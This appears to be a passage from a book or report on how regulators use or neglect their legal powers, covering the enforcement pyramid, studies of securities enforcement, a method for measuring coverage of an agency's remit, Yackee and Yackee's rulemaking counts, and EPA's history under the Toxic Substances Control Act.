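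### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) makes the best-known argument that a regulator should rarely need its harshest sanctions. It presents enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator begins by persuading, moves up a level if the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down if it starts to. Since firms can see that refusing will lead to something worse, most give in early. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that having severe sanctions available makes it easier for a regulator to be gentle first.

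On this account, an agency's record should have many entries for advice, fewer for warnings and almost none for revoked licences. But an agency that neglects its stronger powers can also have almost no revoked licences on its record. Suppose a food regulator advises 1,000 firms. Sixty ignore the advice and get warnings, eight ignore the warnings and get fines, and all eight then comply. A water regulator also advises 1,000 firms, 400 ignore the advice, and the regulator takes no further action. Neither regulator has revoked a licence. Researchers can tell them apart by following the firms that refused to comply and checking whether the regulator took the next step.

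Critics object that firms may not believe a threat they have never seen anyone carry out. A city's only water company, for example, has good reason to doubt that the regulator will revoke its licence, because doing so could leave the city without water. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this problem and wanted several intermediate sanctions, because a regulator that has only a drastic sanction will seldom dare to use it. Long disuse also weakens a power because the officials who knew how to build a case retire, and no court has ever confirmed that the power works as the agency assumes.

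Bhattacharya and Daouk's *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002) provides some support for the objection. Of 103 countries with stock markets, 87 had laws against insider trading, which is trading on confidential information about a company, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. The cost of equity, roughly the return that investors demand for holding shares, did not change when a country introduced such a law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. Governments may have started prosecuting at the same time as they made other reforms, so the prosecution may not explain the whole fall. The finding doesn't contradict the pyramid, which also allows for a power to be used only occasionally. But it suggests that investors see a large difference between a power a government has used once and one it has never used.

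### How the choice of measure changed a finding

Researchers have disagreed about whether public enforcement (enforcement by a government agency) helps stock markets grow. Their dispute shows how much the answer can depend on whether they measure securities regulators' powers or something closer to their activity.

For *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer had one lawyer in each of 49 countries answer a questionnaire about the law as it stood in December 2000. They used the answers to build three scores, each from 0 to 1. Two covered private enforcement: how much information companies must disclose when they sell shares to the public, and how easily investors can sue if that information is misleading. The third, for public enforcement, was the average of five parts: the regulator's independence and focus, its power to make rules, its power to investigate,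 the orders that authorities could issue, and the criminal penalties available. This third score was essentially a measure of the regulator's remit, and it was 0.90 for the United States and 0 for Japan.

They then used regression to estimate how seven outcomes varied with public enforcement, holding constant national income per person, the efficiency of the courts and the rights of shareholders. One outcome was the value of shares held by outside investors, divided by GDP. The coefficient on public enforcement was 0.34, so a country scoring 1 would have a market larger by 34% of GDP than an otherwise similar country scoring 0. The estimate was weakly significant, at the 10% level. Public enforcement was also significant for the value of new share offerings, but not for the other five outcomes.

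When La Porta and colleagues put all three scores into the same regression, the coefficient on public enforcement fell to 0.19, with a standard error of 0.18, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Public enforcement was not significant for any of the seven outcomes, whereas disclosure was significant for all of them. They concluded that public enforcement had "a modest role at best". According to Jackson and Roe, the World Bank later advised that private enforcement did more to develop financial markets.

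That conclusion was not fully settled. In an October 2002 draft with the same title and number of countries, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002) had reported that public enforcement did benefit securities markets, especially where the government bureaucracy was efficient. In the published article, public enforcement was still associated with larger markets, more listed firms and more new share offerings among the richer half of countries, although the effect came only from the power to make rules.

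Jackson and Roe kept the method but replaced the powers score with the securities regulator's resources, measured as staff per million people and budget per billion dollars of GDP. Their main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34, though gaps in the other data reduced the number of countries in each regression. The table gives their results for the same outcome, the value of shares held by outside investors divided by GDP.

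| Measures in the regression | Countries | Coefficient on powers score | Coefficient on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers only | 49 | 0.34 (10% level) | – |
| Staff only | 33 | – | 0.015 (1% level) |
| Staff and powers | 33 | 0.38 (not significant) | 0.011 (5% level) |
| Budget only | 29 | – | 0.0017 (1% level) |
| Budget and powers | 29 | 0.50 (5% level) | 0.0012 (5% level) |

The resource coefficients look small because of their units. The staff coefficient of 0.015 means that ten more regulators per million people were associated with a market larger by about 15% of GDP. The budget coefficients are for each extra $1,000 per billion dollars of GDP. The last row, where the powers score remained significant alongside budget, is an exception. Across four measures of market size, 14 of 16 resource coefficients were significant, compared with 3 of 12 for the powers score.

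With newer data and controls for private enforcement, a one-standard-deviation increase in the regulatory budget, about $109,000 per billion dollars of GDP, was associated with a near doubling of the average country's stock market. That figure deserves caution because in the older data in the table, which count only shares held by outsiders, the same increase corresponds to a stock market larger by about 18% of GDP.

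The findings differ partly because regulators' powers and funding often don't match. France scored 0.77 for powers, well above average, but its regulator's budget was about a third of the mean. The Netherlands scored slightly below average for powers but well above average for resources. Scores for powers also varied with the index used. A rival index, based on the penalties for one kind of suspect transaction, had a correlation of −0.11 with La Porta and colleagues' score.

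La Porta and colleagues had already tried using staffing as a measure. They found that the number of employees was not significant, and that dividing countries into those with well-staffed and poorly staffed regulators made little difference to their results. Jackson and Roe observed that La Porta and colleagues didn't appear to have adjusted the number of employees for the size of the country. If so, a regulator with 500 employees would have counted the same in Luxembourg as in India.

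The later study is not conclusive. It covers so few countries that a handful can drive the result. Nigeria's reported budget, relative to GDP, was four times that of the United States, and Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point, corruption or a payroll full of people who did little work. When they reran their fullest models with a technique that limits the influence of extreme cases, the share of significant coefficients on resources fell from 96% to 50%, compared with 63% for disclosure. A different correction gave 71% for resources and 54% for disclosure. Resources also did not predict how widely ownership of firms was spread among shareholders, or how efficient and stable markets were.

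Reverse causation is a more basic problem, because large markets may lead governments to hire more regulators. One reader compared securities regulators to motor vehicle registries, which collect more fees and hire more clerks when people drive more, even though hiring clerks doesn't cause more driving. Jackson and Roe replied that politicians usually set regulators' budgets and often increase them after a crisis. Congress cut the SEC's funding when the stock market did well in the 1990s, then raised it after the Enron accounting scandal. Jackson and Roe still thought causation probably ran in both directions, and their statistical attempts to isolate one direction were inconclusive.

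Budgets are also an imperfect measure of enforcement. Jackson and Roe considered counting fines and cases instead, but many countries had no data, and a low count might mean that a strong regulator had deterred violations. *Law and the Market* (Coffee, 2007) compared countries on both spending and penalties. Its spending results supported Jackson and Roe, according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

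Later researchers found better ways to deal with causation. In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) used the fact that European Union countries adopted the same directives on market abuse and transparency at different times, for reasons such as the pace of national legislation. Shares became easier to trade after adoption, and more so in countries that implemented the rules strictly and had a history of stringent regulation. Christensen and colleagues note that the gap between these countries and those with weaker regulation widened even as their laws became more alike. This is hard to explain if the text of the law matters most.

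Jackson and Zhang (2024) reviewed the literature in *Does Public Enforcement Work?*. They acknowledge that the early comparisons between countries were poorly suited to showing causation, but they believe newer work has established that enforcement affects markets, as they explain in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Jackson is hardly a neutral judge of this dispute. Several of the studies they emphasize concern the SEC, which had about three times as many staff per million people as the median regulator in Jackson and Roe's main sample. Those studies are therefore better evidence about the United States than about whether a poor country should spend money on more regulators, which was the kind of question the World Bank had been trying to answer.

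## Matching remit to activity and measuring the gap

The coder next matches each activity in the log to a function on the list. Most entries are easy to place, such as an inspection report, which belongs with inspections. The coder should write rules for the harder entries before starting, because anyone who decides case by case will be tempted to be generous to an agency they like.

### Assigning activities to functions

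The best clue to which function an activity belongs under is a legal citation. An agency that issues an order often has to name the section of the act that authorizes the order, and the coder can look up which function is based on that section. If there is no citation, the coder picks the function whose wording most narrowly describes what the agency did. For example, a letter urging a toymaker to change its paint is coded as advice, even if the inspector meant it as the first step towards a recall.

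Some activities fit several functions. Suppose an agency's remit lists inspection and testing. An inspector spends six hours at a factory and brings back a paint sample, which a chemist spends two hours testing. Both functions count as used, because each left its own record. The coder should enter six hours under inspection and two under testing, since entering all eight under both would credit the agency with 16 hours. If the timesheets give only the total, the coder can start with an equal split but should check whether other splits change the result.

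Other work fits no function. Payroll and computer support help with everything, so the coder can leave them out or spread them across the functions in proportion to the hours already there. Both methods give the same shares. Work with a purpose of its own, such as the toy agency's leaflets, is unlisted activity and gets a separate row. Many founding acts have a catch-all clause that lets an agency do anything that helps it carry out its functions. Such a clause may well make the leaflets lawful, but a coder who lists it as a function will never find any unlisted activity, because everything will fit.

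After placing every activity, the coder goes back to the functions that still have no activities and searches for each one again, using its section number and any other names for the task. An agency may publish its test results on a laboratory's website or call its inspections "assurance visits". It also helps if a second coder places a sample of the activities independently, as with the coding of the remit.

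### Three measures and a worked case

The simplest measure is *coverage*, the share of listed functions with recorded activity in the period studied:

coverage = functions with recorded activity / functions listed

The second measure is the same fraction, calculated separately for mandatory and permissive functions so that neglected duties aren't counted together with unused options.

The third measure compares how an agency divides its resources with how someone expected it to divide them:

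D = ½ Σ|p − q|

Here p is a function's expected share of resources and q is its actual share. The coder finds the difference for each function, ignores minus signs, adds the differences and halves the total. Halving is needed because each misplaced hour is counted twice, once for the function that gained it and once for the function that lost it. D is the fraction of resources the agency would have to move to match the expected shares, and it is 0 if they already match. Sociologists use the same formula to measure residential segregation.

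In this invented example, a product-safety agency has eight functions, four of them mandatory. The table shows how its staff divided their time among the functions over five years, and how much each would have received under an equal split.

| Function | Status | Actual share (%) | Equal share (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect factories and importers | Mandatory | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
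| Investigate injuries | Mandatory | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Publish a list of dangerous products | Mandatory | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Review safety standards | Mandatory | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Test products | Permissive | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Advise small firms | Permissive | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Order recalls | Permissive | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Fine companies | Permissive | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **100** | **95** |

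Five of the eight functions have recorded activity, so coverage is 62.5%. It is 75% for mandatory functions (three of four) and 50% for permissive ones (two of four). The differences add up to 95 percentage points, and D is half of that, or 0.475.

The most serious finding is probably the missing review of standards, which the agency had a duty to carry out. The overall coverage figure doesn't reflect this because it counts mandatory functions and optional powers equally. An agency that used all four of its optional powers but performed only one of its four mandatory functions would also score 62.5%.

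### How the coder's choices change the numbers

D is as high as 0.475 mostly because of the choice of equal shares as the baseline. A sensible agency would not spend as much time publishing a list as inspecting factories. To bring D to zero, this agency would have to cut inspections from half of its staff time to an eighth, which would probably make products less safe.

Other baselines give quite different answers. The coder could give each mandatory function twice the weight of a permissive one. Another baseline could use the agency's planned split of staff time, for example 45% for inspections, 15% for investigations, 10% each for publishing the list and testing products, and 5% for each of the other four functions.

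| Baseline | D |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.475 |
| Double weight for mandatory functions | 0.43 |
| The agency's plan | 0.15 |

A plan or budget is usually the best baseline, because somebody responsible for the agency chose it. One set by the legislature or a minister is better still, since an agency writing its own plan can describe what it already does. Without a plan or budget, the coder would do better to publish the actual shares and leave D out.

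Splitting a used function raises coverage, as it did for the toy agency. Here, dividing inspections into factories and importers would raise it from 62.5% to 66.7% (six of nine functions). Splitting an unused function lowers coverage, so dividing recalls into toys and appliances would reduce it to 55.6% (five of nine).

D measured against equal shares also changes when a function is split. If inspectors spent 30% of all staff time on factories and 20% on importers, splitting inspection into those two functions would reduce D from 0.475 to 0.41. D is more stable when measured against a plan. Splitting a function then leaves D unchanged if planned and actual time divide in the same proportions. Otherwise D can rise but cannot fall, because the finer list may reveal a mismatch that the coarser one hid.

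The maximum value of D also depends on the number of functions listed. Against a baseline of equal shares, an agency that put all its resources into one function would score the maximum, which is 0.875 with eight functions and 0.75 with four. D is therefore hard to compare on this baseline between agencies with different numbers of functions, even if the same coder wrote both lists.

Unlisted activity needs its own row in the calculation, with an expected share of zero. If the product-safety agency had spent a fifth of its staff time on unlisted work and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, D against equal shares would be 0.51. Leaving out the unlisted work would bring D back to 0.475 and hide where a fifth of the staff time went.

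A different weakness of coverage is that a single leaflet counts as much as 5,000 inspections. One remedy is to count only functions that take up a minimum share of staff time. Only four of the eight functions took at least 10%, so coverage at that threshold is 50%. But some functions, such as ordering recalls, may be important even if they take very little time, so the threshold figure should supplement the basic one.

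If the act requires a review of standards every five years, a two-year study could also find no review at an agency that is exactly on schedule. The coder should calculate a second coverage figure that excludes any function the agency had no occasion to use. If no company committed an offence that the agency could fine, coverage is five of the remaining seven functions, or 71%. [A zero can have other innocent explanations](#), so the coder should publish the full table alongside the percentages.

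### Global Integrity's scores for law and practice

Timesheets are rarely available to researchers who compare whole countries, so many rely on expert scoring instead. Global Integrity, a nonprofit that studied governance and corruption, asked separate questions about a country's rules "in law" and what happened "in practice". Its 2011 report covered 31 countries with 320 indicators and drew on more than 100 local journalists and researchers, according to the nonprofit's *29 out of 31 countries assessed fail at enforcing political finance laws* (2012).

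In the Uganda scorecard by Global Integrity (2011), questions about the law had yes-or-no answers, while most questions about practice were scored 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with written descriptions of what would earn 0, 50 and 100. The researcher explained each answer and listed sources.

One pair of questions covered whether the country's anti-corruption agency was protected from political interference, in law and in practice. Uganda got a yes on the law because its constitution made the Inspectorate of Government independent. Under the instructions, a legally separate agency got a yes even if partisans staffed it, because staffing belonged under the question about practice. For that question, the researcher reported that the Inspectorate had gone two years with only an acting head because the president had not made a permanent appointment. According to another answer, it had about 450 staff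 but needed 650 to carry out its mandate.

Global Integrity gave Uganda 98 out of 100 for its legal framework and 51 for implementation, and called the 47-point difference the *implementation gap*. It had started publishing such gaps in 2007. In an earlier assessment Uganda had scored 99.6 for its laws, and Norah Mallaney of Global Integrity wrote that no other country had shown so large a gap.

A combined score would hide most of the gap between laws and their implementation. Uganda's overall score in 2011 was 72, which Global Integrity labelled "moderate", although it labelled the laws "very strong" and their implementation "very weak". Mallaney's colleague Shahryar Malik found that Uganda had consistently outscored Ghana overall, even though Ghana had much stronger law enforcement. Uganda's excellent laws had pulled up its average.

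Uganda's 47-point gap is the difference between two averages of answers to different questions, so it does not mean that the country failed to enforce 47% of its laws. Full marks were much harder to get for practice than for law. To score 100 on public health inspections, for example, a government had to inspect in a way that ensured comprehensive compliance by all businesses, whereas a law usually needed only to exist. Even a well-run country could therefore have had a gap.

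Researchers also sometimes answered questions about practice by describing the law. Asked whether the Inspectorate had sufficient powers in practice, the researcher mostly listed its legal powers, such as searching premises and freezing bank accounts. Answers like that can make the gap look smaller than it is. For a reader interested in a specific activity, such as inspections, the narrower scores are often more useful than the national gap. Uganda got 33 for enforcing basic health, environmental and safety standards on businesses, and the researcher commented that officials rarely carried out public health inspections.

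Global Integrity later ran a similar project in all 54 African countries. According to its *Africa Integrity Indicators* (2018), researchers had to give at least three references for each score, and reviewers checked the work without knowing who had done it. Legal questions gained a middle score of 50 for mixed answers. But from July 2018 the project concentrated on practice, as Global Integrity explains, so users could no longer calculate the gap from the newer scores alone.

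The OECD publishes a similar measure for rules on corruption and public integrity. It takes a list of standard regulations and compares the average share that countries have in place with the average share they implement. In one round, the OECD found a gap of 17 percentage points across its members. This gap is closer to coverage than Global Integrity's, because both figures are shares of a list. The OECD's *Countries continue investing in their anti-corruption and integrity frameworks* (2026), which describes a study of 62 countries, reports that governments still find it hard to put their reforms into practice.

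### Yackee and Yackee's count of statutes and rules

Some remits generate records that allow researchers to count agencies' responses instead of scoring them. In *From Legislation to Regulation*, Yackee and Yackee (2016) asked how often US agencies issue a binding rule after Congress authorizes one. They found that surprisingly few researchers had tested this, despite decades of debate about whether Congress controls the bureaucracy.

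Yackee and Yackee studied 17 agencies, all in the Department of the Interior. The four that wrote most of its rules were the National Park Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The department deals with so many subjects that its nickname is "the Department of Everything Else". They offer this variety as a reason to expect similar results elsewhere, though they studied only one department.

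They searched the texts of federal laws and found 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Department of the Interior new authority to make rules. They classified a statute as mandatory if at least one clause ordered the department to make a rule, with wording such as "shall issue" or "shall prescribe". They treated a clause as permissive if it ordered a rule only when the Secretary believed that certain conditions held, because the Secretary could decide that they didn't. This gave 72 mandatory statutes and 318 permissive ones.

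To link statutes to rules, Yackee and Yackee relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal rulemaking. Under its usual procedure, known as notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment and then issues a final version. The proposal must cite the legal authority for the rule. The researchers collected the department's proposals up to 1990, traced the citations to particular statutes and checked whether a final rule followed. About 80% of the proposals led to one.

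Many proposals cited sections of the US Code, whose numbering changes over time, so Yackee and Yackee consulted historical editions to find the original statute. When a proposal cited several statutes, they counted it as a response to each. About 6% of proposals cited no authority.

| Wording of statute | Statutes | Followed by a binding rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 72 | 45 | 63% |
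| Permissive | 318 | 115 | 36% |
| All | 390 | 160 | 41% |

The 41% is similar to a coverage figure, and the first two rows show the split between mandatory and permissive. However, the unit is a statute rather than a function, and one rule was enough for a statute to count as answered. If Congress ordered five rules in one statute and the department issued one, that statute went into the 63%. Yackee and Yackee could not use a finer unit because agencies rarely specified which clause they were relying on. The study also leaves out other tasks, such as issuing licences and writing reports to Congress.

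The odds of a rule were about 2.9 times as high under statutes with mandatory wording (45 to 27) as under permissive ones (115 to 203). Part of this could reflect other differences between the statutes, so Yackee and Yackee used regressions that controlled for factors including the agency, the decade, the length of the statute and how often scholars had cited it. In their three main models, mandatory wording multiplied the odds by between 2.1 and 2.5. In the simplest model, it raised the predicted chance of a rule from about 38% to 56%.

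Deadlines seemed to help too, but the evidence is weaker. Only 27 of the 390 statutes had one, and none did before 1967. The effect was not statistically significant in the simplest model and was significant only at the 10% level in the other two main models, where a deadline raised the predicted chance of a rule by about 22 and 31 percentage points. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, report that agencies regularly miss statutory deadlines and sometimes never issue the required rule.

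These results don't quite establish that changing "may" to "shall" would produce more rules. Congress may have used firmer wording when it cared more about a subject, or when the department already wanted to act. The regressions included rough measures of a statute's importance, but no direct measure of what the department wanted.

### What a missing rule can mean

Yackee and Yackee found no final rule for 230 of the statutes. They concluded that agencies respond imperfectly to Congress, and thought many readers would be troubled that agencies had failed to regulate even when ordered to. But a missing rule can have other explanations, and they address some of these better than others.

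One possible explanation is that the department ran out of time. For a statute passed in 1987, it had only about three years to propose a rule before the data ended. Among statutes that did lead to a proposal, the median wait was 19 months, so three years would often have been enough. As a check, Yackee and Yackee looked only at statutes passed by 1980, which gave the department at least ten years. The share followed by a rule hardly changed, at 42% overall, 67% for mandatory statutes and 37% for permissive ones.

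Subtracting those figures from the full results leaves 55 statutes passed after 1980, of which 20 (36%) led to a rule. Some of these later statutes may therefore have needed more time, but there were too few of them to change the main finding. The study's end date is also unlikely to explain why some mandatory statutes had gone without a rule for 20 years or more.

The department may also have issued guidance. Yackee and Yackee didn't count policy statements or advice letters, and they argue that this hardly matters because such documents lack the force of law and Congress had asked for rules. Their argument is convincing for the mandatory statutes but less so for the permissive ones, because Congress had left the choice to the department and a letter explaining the new law might have been enough. A count of binding rules would leave out such a letter, but a coder measuring the department's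 activity should record it.

The data may also omit some binding rules, because the study began with published proposals and could not pick up rules issued without one. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about public property from notice and comment, and managing public land is a large part of the Interior Department's work. An agency can also skip notice and comment for good cause, such as an emergency. Yackee and Yackee did not count rules issued under these exemptions. They suspected that the department rarely made rules through the act's formal, trial-like procedures, but those are a separate route.

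Yackee and Yackee also did not test whether an older rule was sufficient. They included only statutes that granted new authority, but new authority does not always create a need for a new rule. Suppose Congress creates a new national park and says that the Secretary may make rules for it. If rules on camping and campfires already apply in every national park, the Park Service has little reason to write new ones, but the study would still count the statute as unanswered.

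Other features of the method raise the figure. A single rule that cited six statutes counted as a response to all six, even if it had little to do with some of them. Yackee and Yackee also looked only at whether a rule existed, not whether it did what Congress wanted. It is therefore hard to say whether 41% understates or overstates how often the department responded.

The 27 mandatory statutes without a rule would be the best place to look further, and they are few enough to check by hand. A researcher could read each one, search the regulations in force when Congress passed it, and look for guidance and for rules issued without a proposal. Testing whether the pattern holds outside the Interior Department would take more data. *RegAuthorities*, by Ampaabeng, Chambers and colleagues, presents a dataset that maps US federal regulations to the statutes behind them, which should make the linking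 much easier. A person would still have to judge whether a statute with no rule needed one.

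## Why regulators leave functions unused

After ruling out every innocent explanation for a zero, a coder knows that the function is dormant, but not why. Sometimes [political leaders have told the agency to stop](#). A function can also lapse because of how legislators wrote the law or because of pressures inside the agency. Several causes often operate at once, and officials tend to name the one that reflects best on them, so evidence from someone else helps.

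### Costly legal tests: the Toxic Substances Control Act

In one of the best-documented cases, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had the power to ban chemicals since 1976 but hardly used it for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act, signed that year, requires EPA to identify and regulate chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2018). Section 6 lets EPA ban a chemical already on the market, or limit how companies make, use and dispose of it.

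Under the act's original wording, EPA "shall" restrict a chemical once it finds an unreasonable risk. That looks mandatory, but a coder following Yackee and Yackee's rule would mark the function as permissive, because the duty arose only if EPA made that finding, and EPA had no duty to look for such risks. The act gave EPA 90 days to review each new chemical but set no schedule for the roughly 62,000 already in commerce when reviews began in 1979.

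The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that EPA had issued rules to control nine chemicals in almost 18 years. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) shows that four of the nine were new chemicals for metalworking fluids, and the other five were existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. A 2013 GAO report, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, still put the number of existing chemicals EPA had controlled at five, out of tens of thousands on the market.

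That comparison may make EPA look worse than it was, since nobody knows how many of those thousands of chemicals pose an unreasonable risk. But the count of five overstates what EPA did, as details in the 2005 audit show.

| Existing chemical | EPA's rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs, used in electrical equipment | Rules on disposal, labelling and exemptions, from the late 1970s | Congress had imposed the ban itself, in the act |
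| Fully halogenated chlorofluoroalkanes, which damage the ozone layer | Ban on nonessential aerosols, 1978 | EPA dropped it in 1995 because a Clean Air Act ban had made it obsolete |
| Dioxin | Limits on disposing of certain wastes, 1980 | A rule under another law replaced it in 1985 |
| Asbestos | Ban on almost all products, 1989 | A court struck down most of it in 1991 |
| Hexavalent chromium | Ban on its use in the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems, 1990 | Still on the books in 2005 |

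The dioxin rule mainly concerned waste at one company's site in Arkansas. Only the chromium ban was both EPA's own choice and still intact when GAO did its audit. Yet a coder calculating coverage would count section 6 as a function EPA had used.

EPA officials blamed the legal tests. To restrict a chemical, EPA had to show that its risk was unreasonable, which in practice meant weighing a rule's costs against its benefits. It had to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. If another federal law could deal with the risk, EPA had to use that law unless it found that acting under section 6 was in the public interest. It also needed "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts normally apply to agency rules. As the officials told GAO, a rule's costs are usually easier to document than the harm it will prevent.

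Getting the evidence was also difficult. EPA could order companies to test a chemical only after finding that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was made in large quantities with substantial exposure. EPA therefore needed considerable information about a chemical before it could require tests to learn more. Officials said these orders took from 2 to 10 years to finalize. By 2005 EPA had issued them for 185 chemicals.

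EPA had trouble banning even asbestos, which should have been an easy case. It started work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that asbestos was a potential carcinogen at any level of exposure. In 1989 it announced a ban on almost all asbestos products, in stages up to 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban and left only the prohibition on new uses.

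The court objected to how EPA had moved from finding asbestos dangerous to banning it. It said EPA should have worked out the costs and benefits of the mildest option first, then moved on to the next. EPA hadn't calculated the effects of intermediate measures because it believed that no level of exposure was safe. The judges were right to question some of the numbers. By EPA's own estimates, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. But the court required a separate analysis of each option, and GAO quotes congressional testimony that doing this "may well be impossible".

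According to Rothschild's (2024) history of the asbestos case, EPA gave up on bans under the old act, which had long been considered a dead letter. EPA officials told GAO in 2006 that the legal standards had generally discouraged them from using the power. They had an obvious interest in blaming the statute, but the court's opinion supports their account.

The court's ruling seems to have led EPA to stop using its power to restrict existing chemicals, but it can't explain the whole record, because EPA had restricted only five in the 15 years before the ruling. In *EPA's Efforts To Identify and Control Harmful Chemicals in Use* (1984), GAO reported that the chemicals program had low priority and that its funding had been falling since fiscal year 1981. The 1994 audit added that EPA generally read the act as favouring the use of other laws.

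### The 2016 amendment and the rules that followed

In 2016 Congress removed the least-burdensome test and told EPA to decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering costs. It also required EPA to evaluate existing chemicals, propose a rule within a year of finding an unreasonable risk, and finish it within two. It kept the substantial-evidence standard.

EPA started using the power again, but slowly. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) looked at the first ten chemicals to go through the new process. EPA finished the opening step on time for all ten, then missed all but one of the later deadlines, partly because of gaps in workforce planning. It issued five major rules in 2024, eight years after the amendment. The table gives the latest known status of those rules and of a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant that Congress had singled out for faster action. Most of the status information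 comes from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's survey, *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), and from later court decisions.

| Chemical | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | In force; a court dismissed all challenges in November |
| Methylene chloride | A court struck the rule down in September |
| Trichloroethylene | Under challenge in court; EPA has postponed the provisions on some exemptions |
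| Perchloroethylene | Lawsuit on hold in June while EPA planned changes to the rule |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Lawsuit on hold in June while EPA planned changes to the rule |
| DecaBDE | A court found the rule too weak in May and sent it back |

EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and set exposure limits for the rest, according to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. The Fifth Circuit held that EPA should have judged the risk of each use separately instead of the chemical as a whole, and that it had no good basis for assuming that workers go without protective equipment. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects and stresses that EPA cannot dismiss information in its record without a robust justification. Congress abolished one burdensome test in 2016, but the substantial-evidence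 standard may now limit EPA in some of the same ways.

The substantial-evidence standard can also count against an agency that does too little. In *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some exposures to decaBDE unregulated, including those from recyclable articles and sewage sludge.

The new asbestos ban survived in court because none of its challengers proved standing, meaning a concrete harm that the court could remedy. The ban covers the remaining uses of chrysotile (the most common type of asbestos), such as in sheet gaskets and some vehicle brakes. Chemical companies' associations thought it too strict, while a union and public health groups thought it too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 ban,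 dismissed all their challenges. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the associations, for instance, hadn't shown which companies belonged to them when they sued. The judges never considered whether EPA's evidence was good enough, so we can learn little from the ban's survival about how hard the legal tests are to meet now.

The amendment is about as close to an experiment as this subject gets. After 25 years without a new ban on an existing chemical, EPA issued several in quick succession, which suggests that the old law was a large part of the problem. But Congress changed several things at once, so the new deadlines may have mattered as much as the easier test. Progress has also been uneven. In mid-2026 EPA still owed proposed rules for fourteen chemicals and final rules for three more, including one it finished evaluating in August 2020. In July, *EPA pushes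 back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026) reported that EPA was giving companies longer to install air monitoring and safety equipment.

### Competing tasks

While EPA was restricting five existing chemicals, it reviewed more than 40,000 new ones. It had a 90-day deadline for new chemicals and no deadline for existing ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains how a difference in incentives can lead people to drop one of their tasks altogether.

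Here is the idea in simple form. Suppose the toy agency divides its effort between inspections, *e1*, and writing safety standards, *e2*. It chooses the two amounts to maximize

b1·e1 + b2·e2 − C(e1 + e2)

*b1* and *b2* are the rewards for a unit of effort on each task. For officials, a reward might be a minister's praise, a larger budget or an easier committee hearing. *C* is the burden of the effort, which depends only on the total, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other.

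If the agency moves an hour from standards to inspections, its costs stay the same, but it gains the reward for an hour of inspections, *b1*, and loses the reward for an hour of standards work, *b2*. When *b1* is larger, the agency gains from every such move, so it stops working on standards entirely. It then adds hours of inspections until the cost of one more hour equals *b1*.

Suppose that an hour of inspections earns the agency a reward of 10 (*b1*), an hour of standards work earns it 9 (*b2*), and the cost is half the square of total hours. The agency does best by spending ten hours on inspections and none on standards, which gives it 100 − 50 = 50. Splitting the ten hours evenly would give it 50 + 45 − 50 = 45. The agency therefore spends no time on standards, even though the reward for them is only 10% lower.

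Rewards often differ because some work is easier to see. A minister can count 400 inspections but may never see the effect of a good standard, which is fewer injuries some years later. Increasing the reward for the visible work can then draw effort away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom used the example of teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores and may stop encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. They argued that a flat salary could be better than a bonus in such cases. Similarly, a new inspection target could end the toy agency's remaining work on standards.

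The all-or-nothing result holds only if both tasks draw on the same pool of effort. If standards have their own staff, the cost becomes half the square of *e1* plus half the square of *e2*, and the agency does ten hours of inspections and nine of standards. This is one argument for giving a neglected function a separate team and budget.

Eric Biber (2009), a law professor, applied this kind of reasoning to US agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. He predicts that agencies will neglect goals that are both hard to measure and in conflict with their main goal. A standard example is the Forest Service, which Congress told in 1960 to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. For decades the service usually favored timber, because timber sales brought in money and gave it a volume of wood to report each year. Wildlife habitat did neither, and logging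 often damaged it.

Splitting an agency with two competing goals would stop it from neglecting one for the other, but the two new agencies would then disagree over how to manage the same forest. Another remedy is to have a second agency check the first one's work, as when federal wildlife officials review projects that may harm endangered species.

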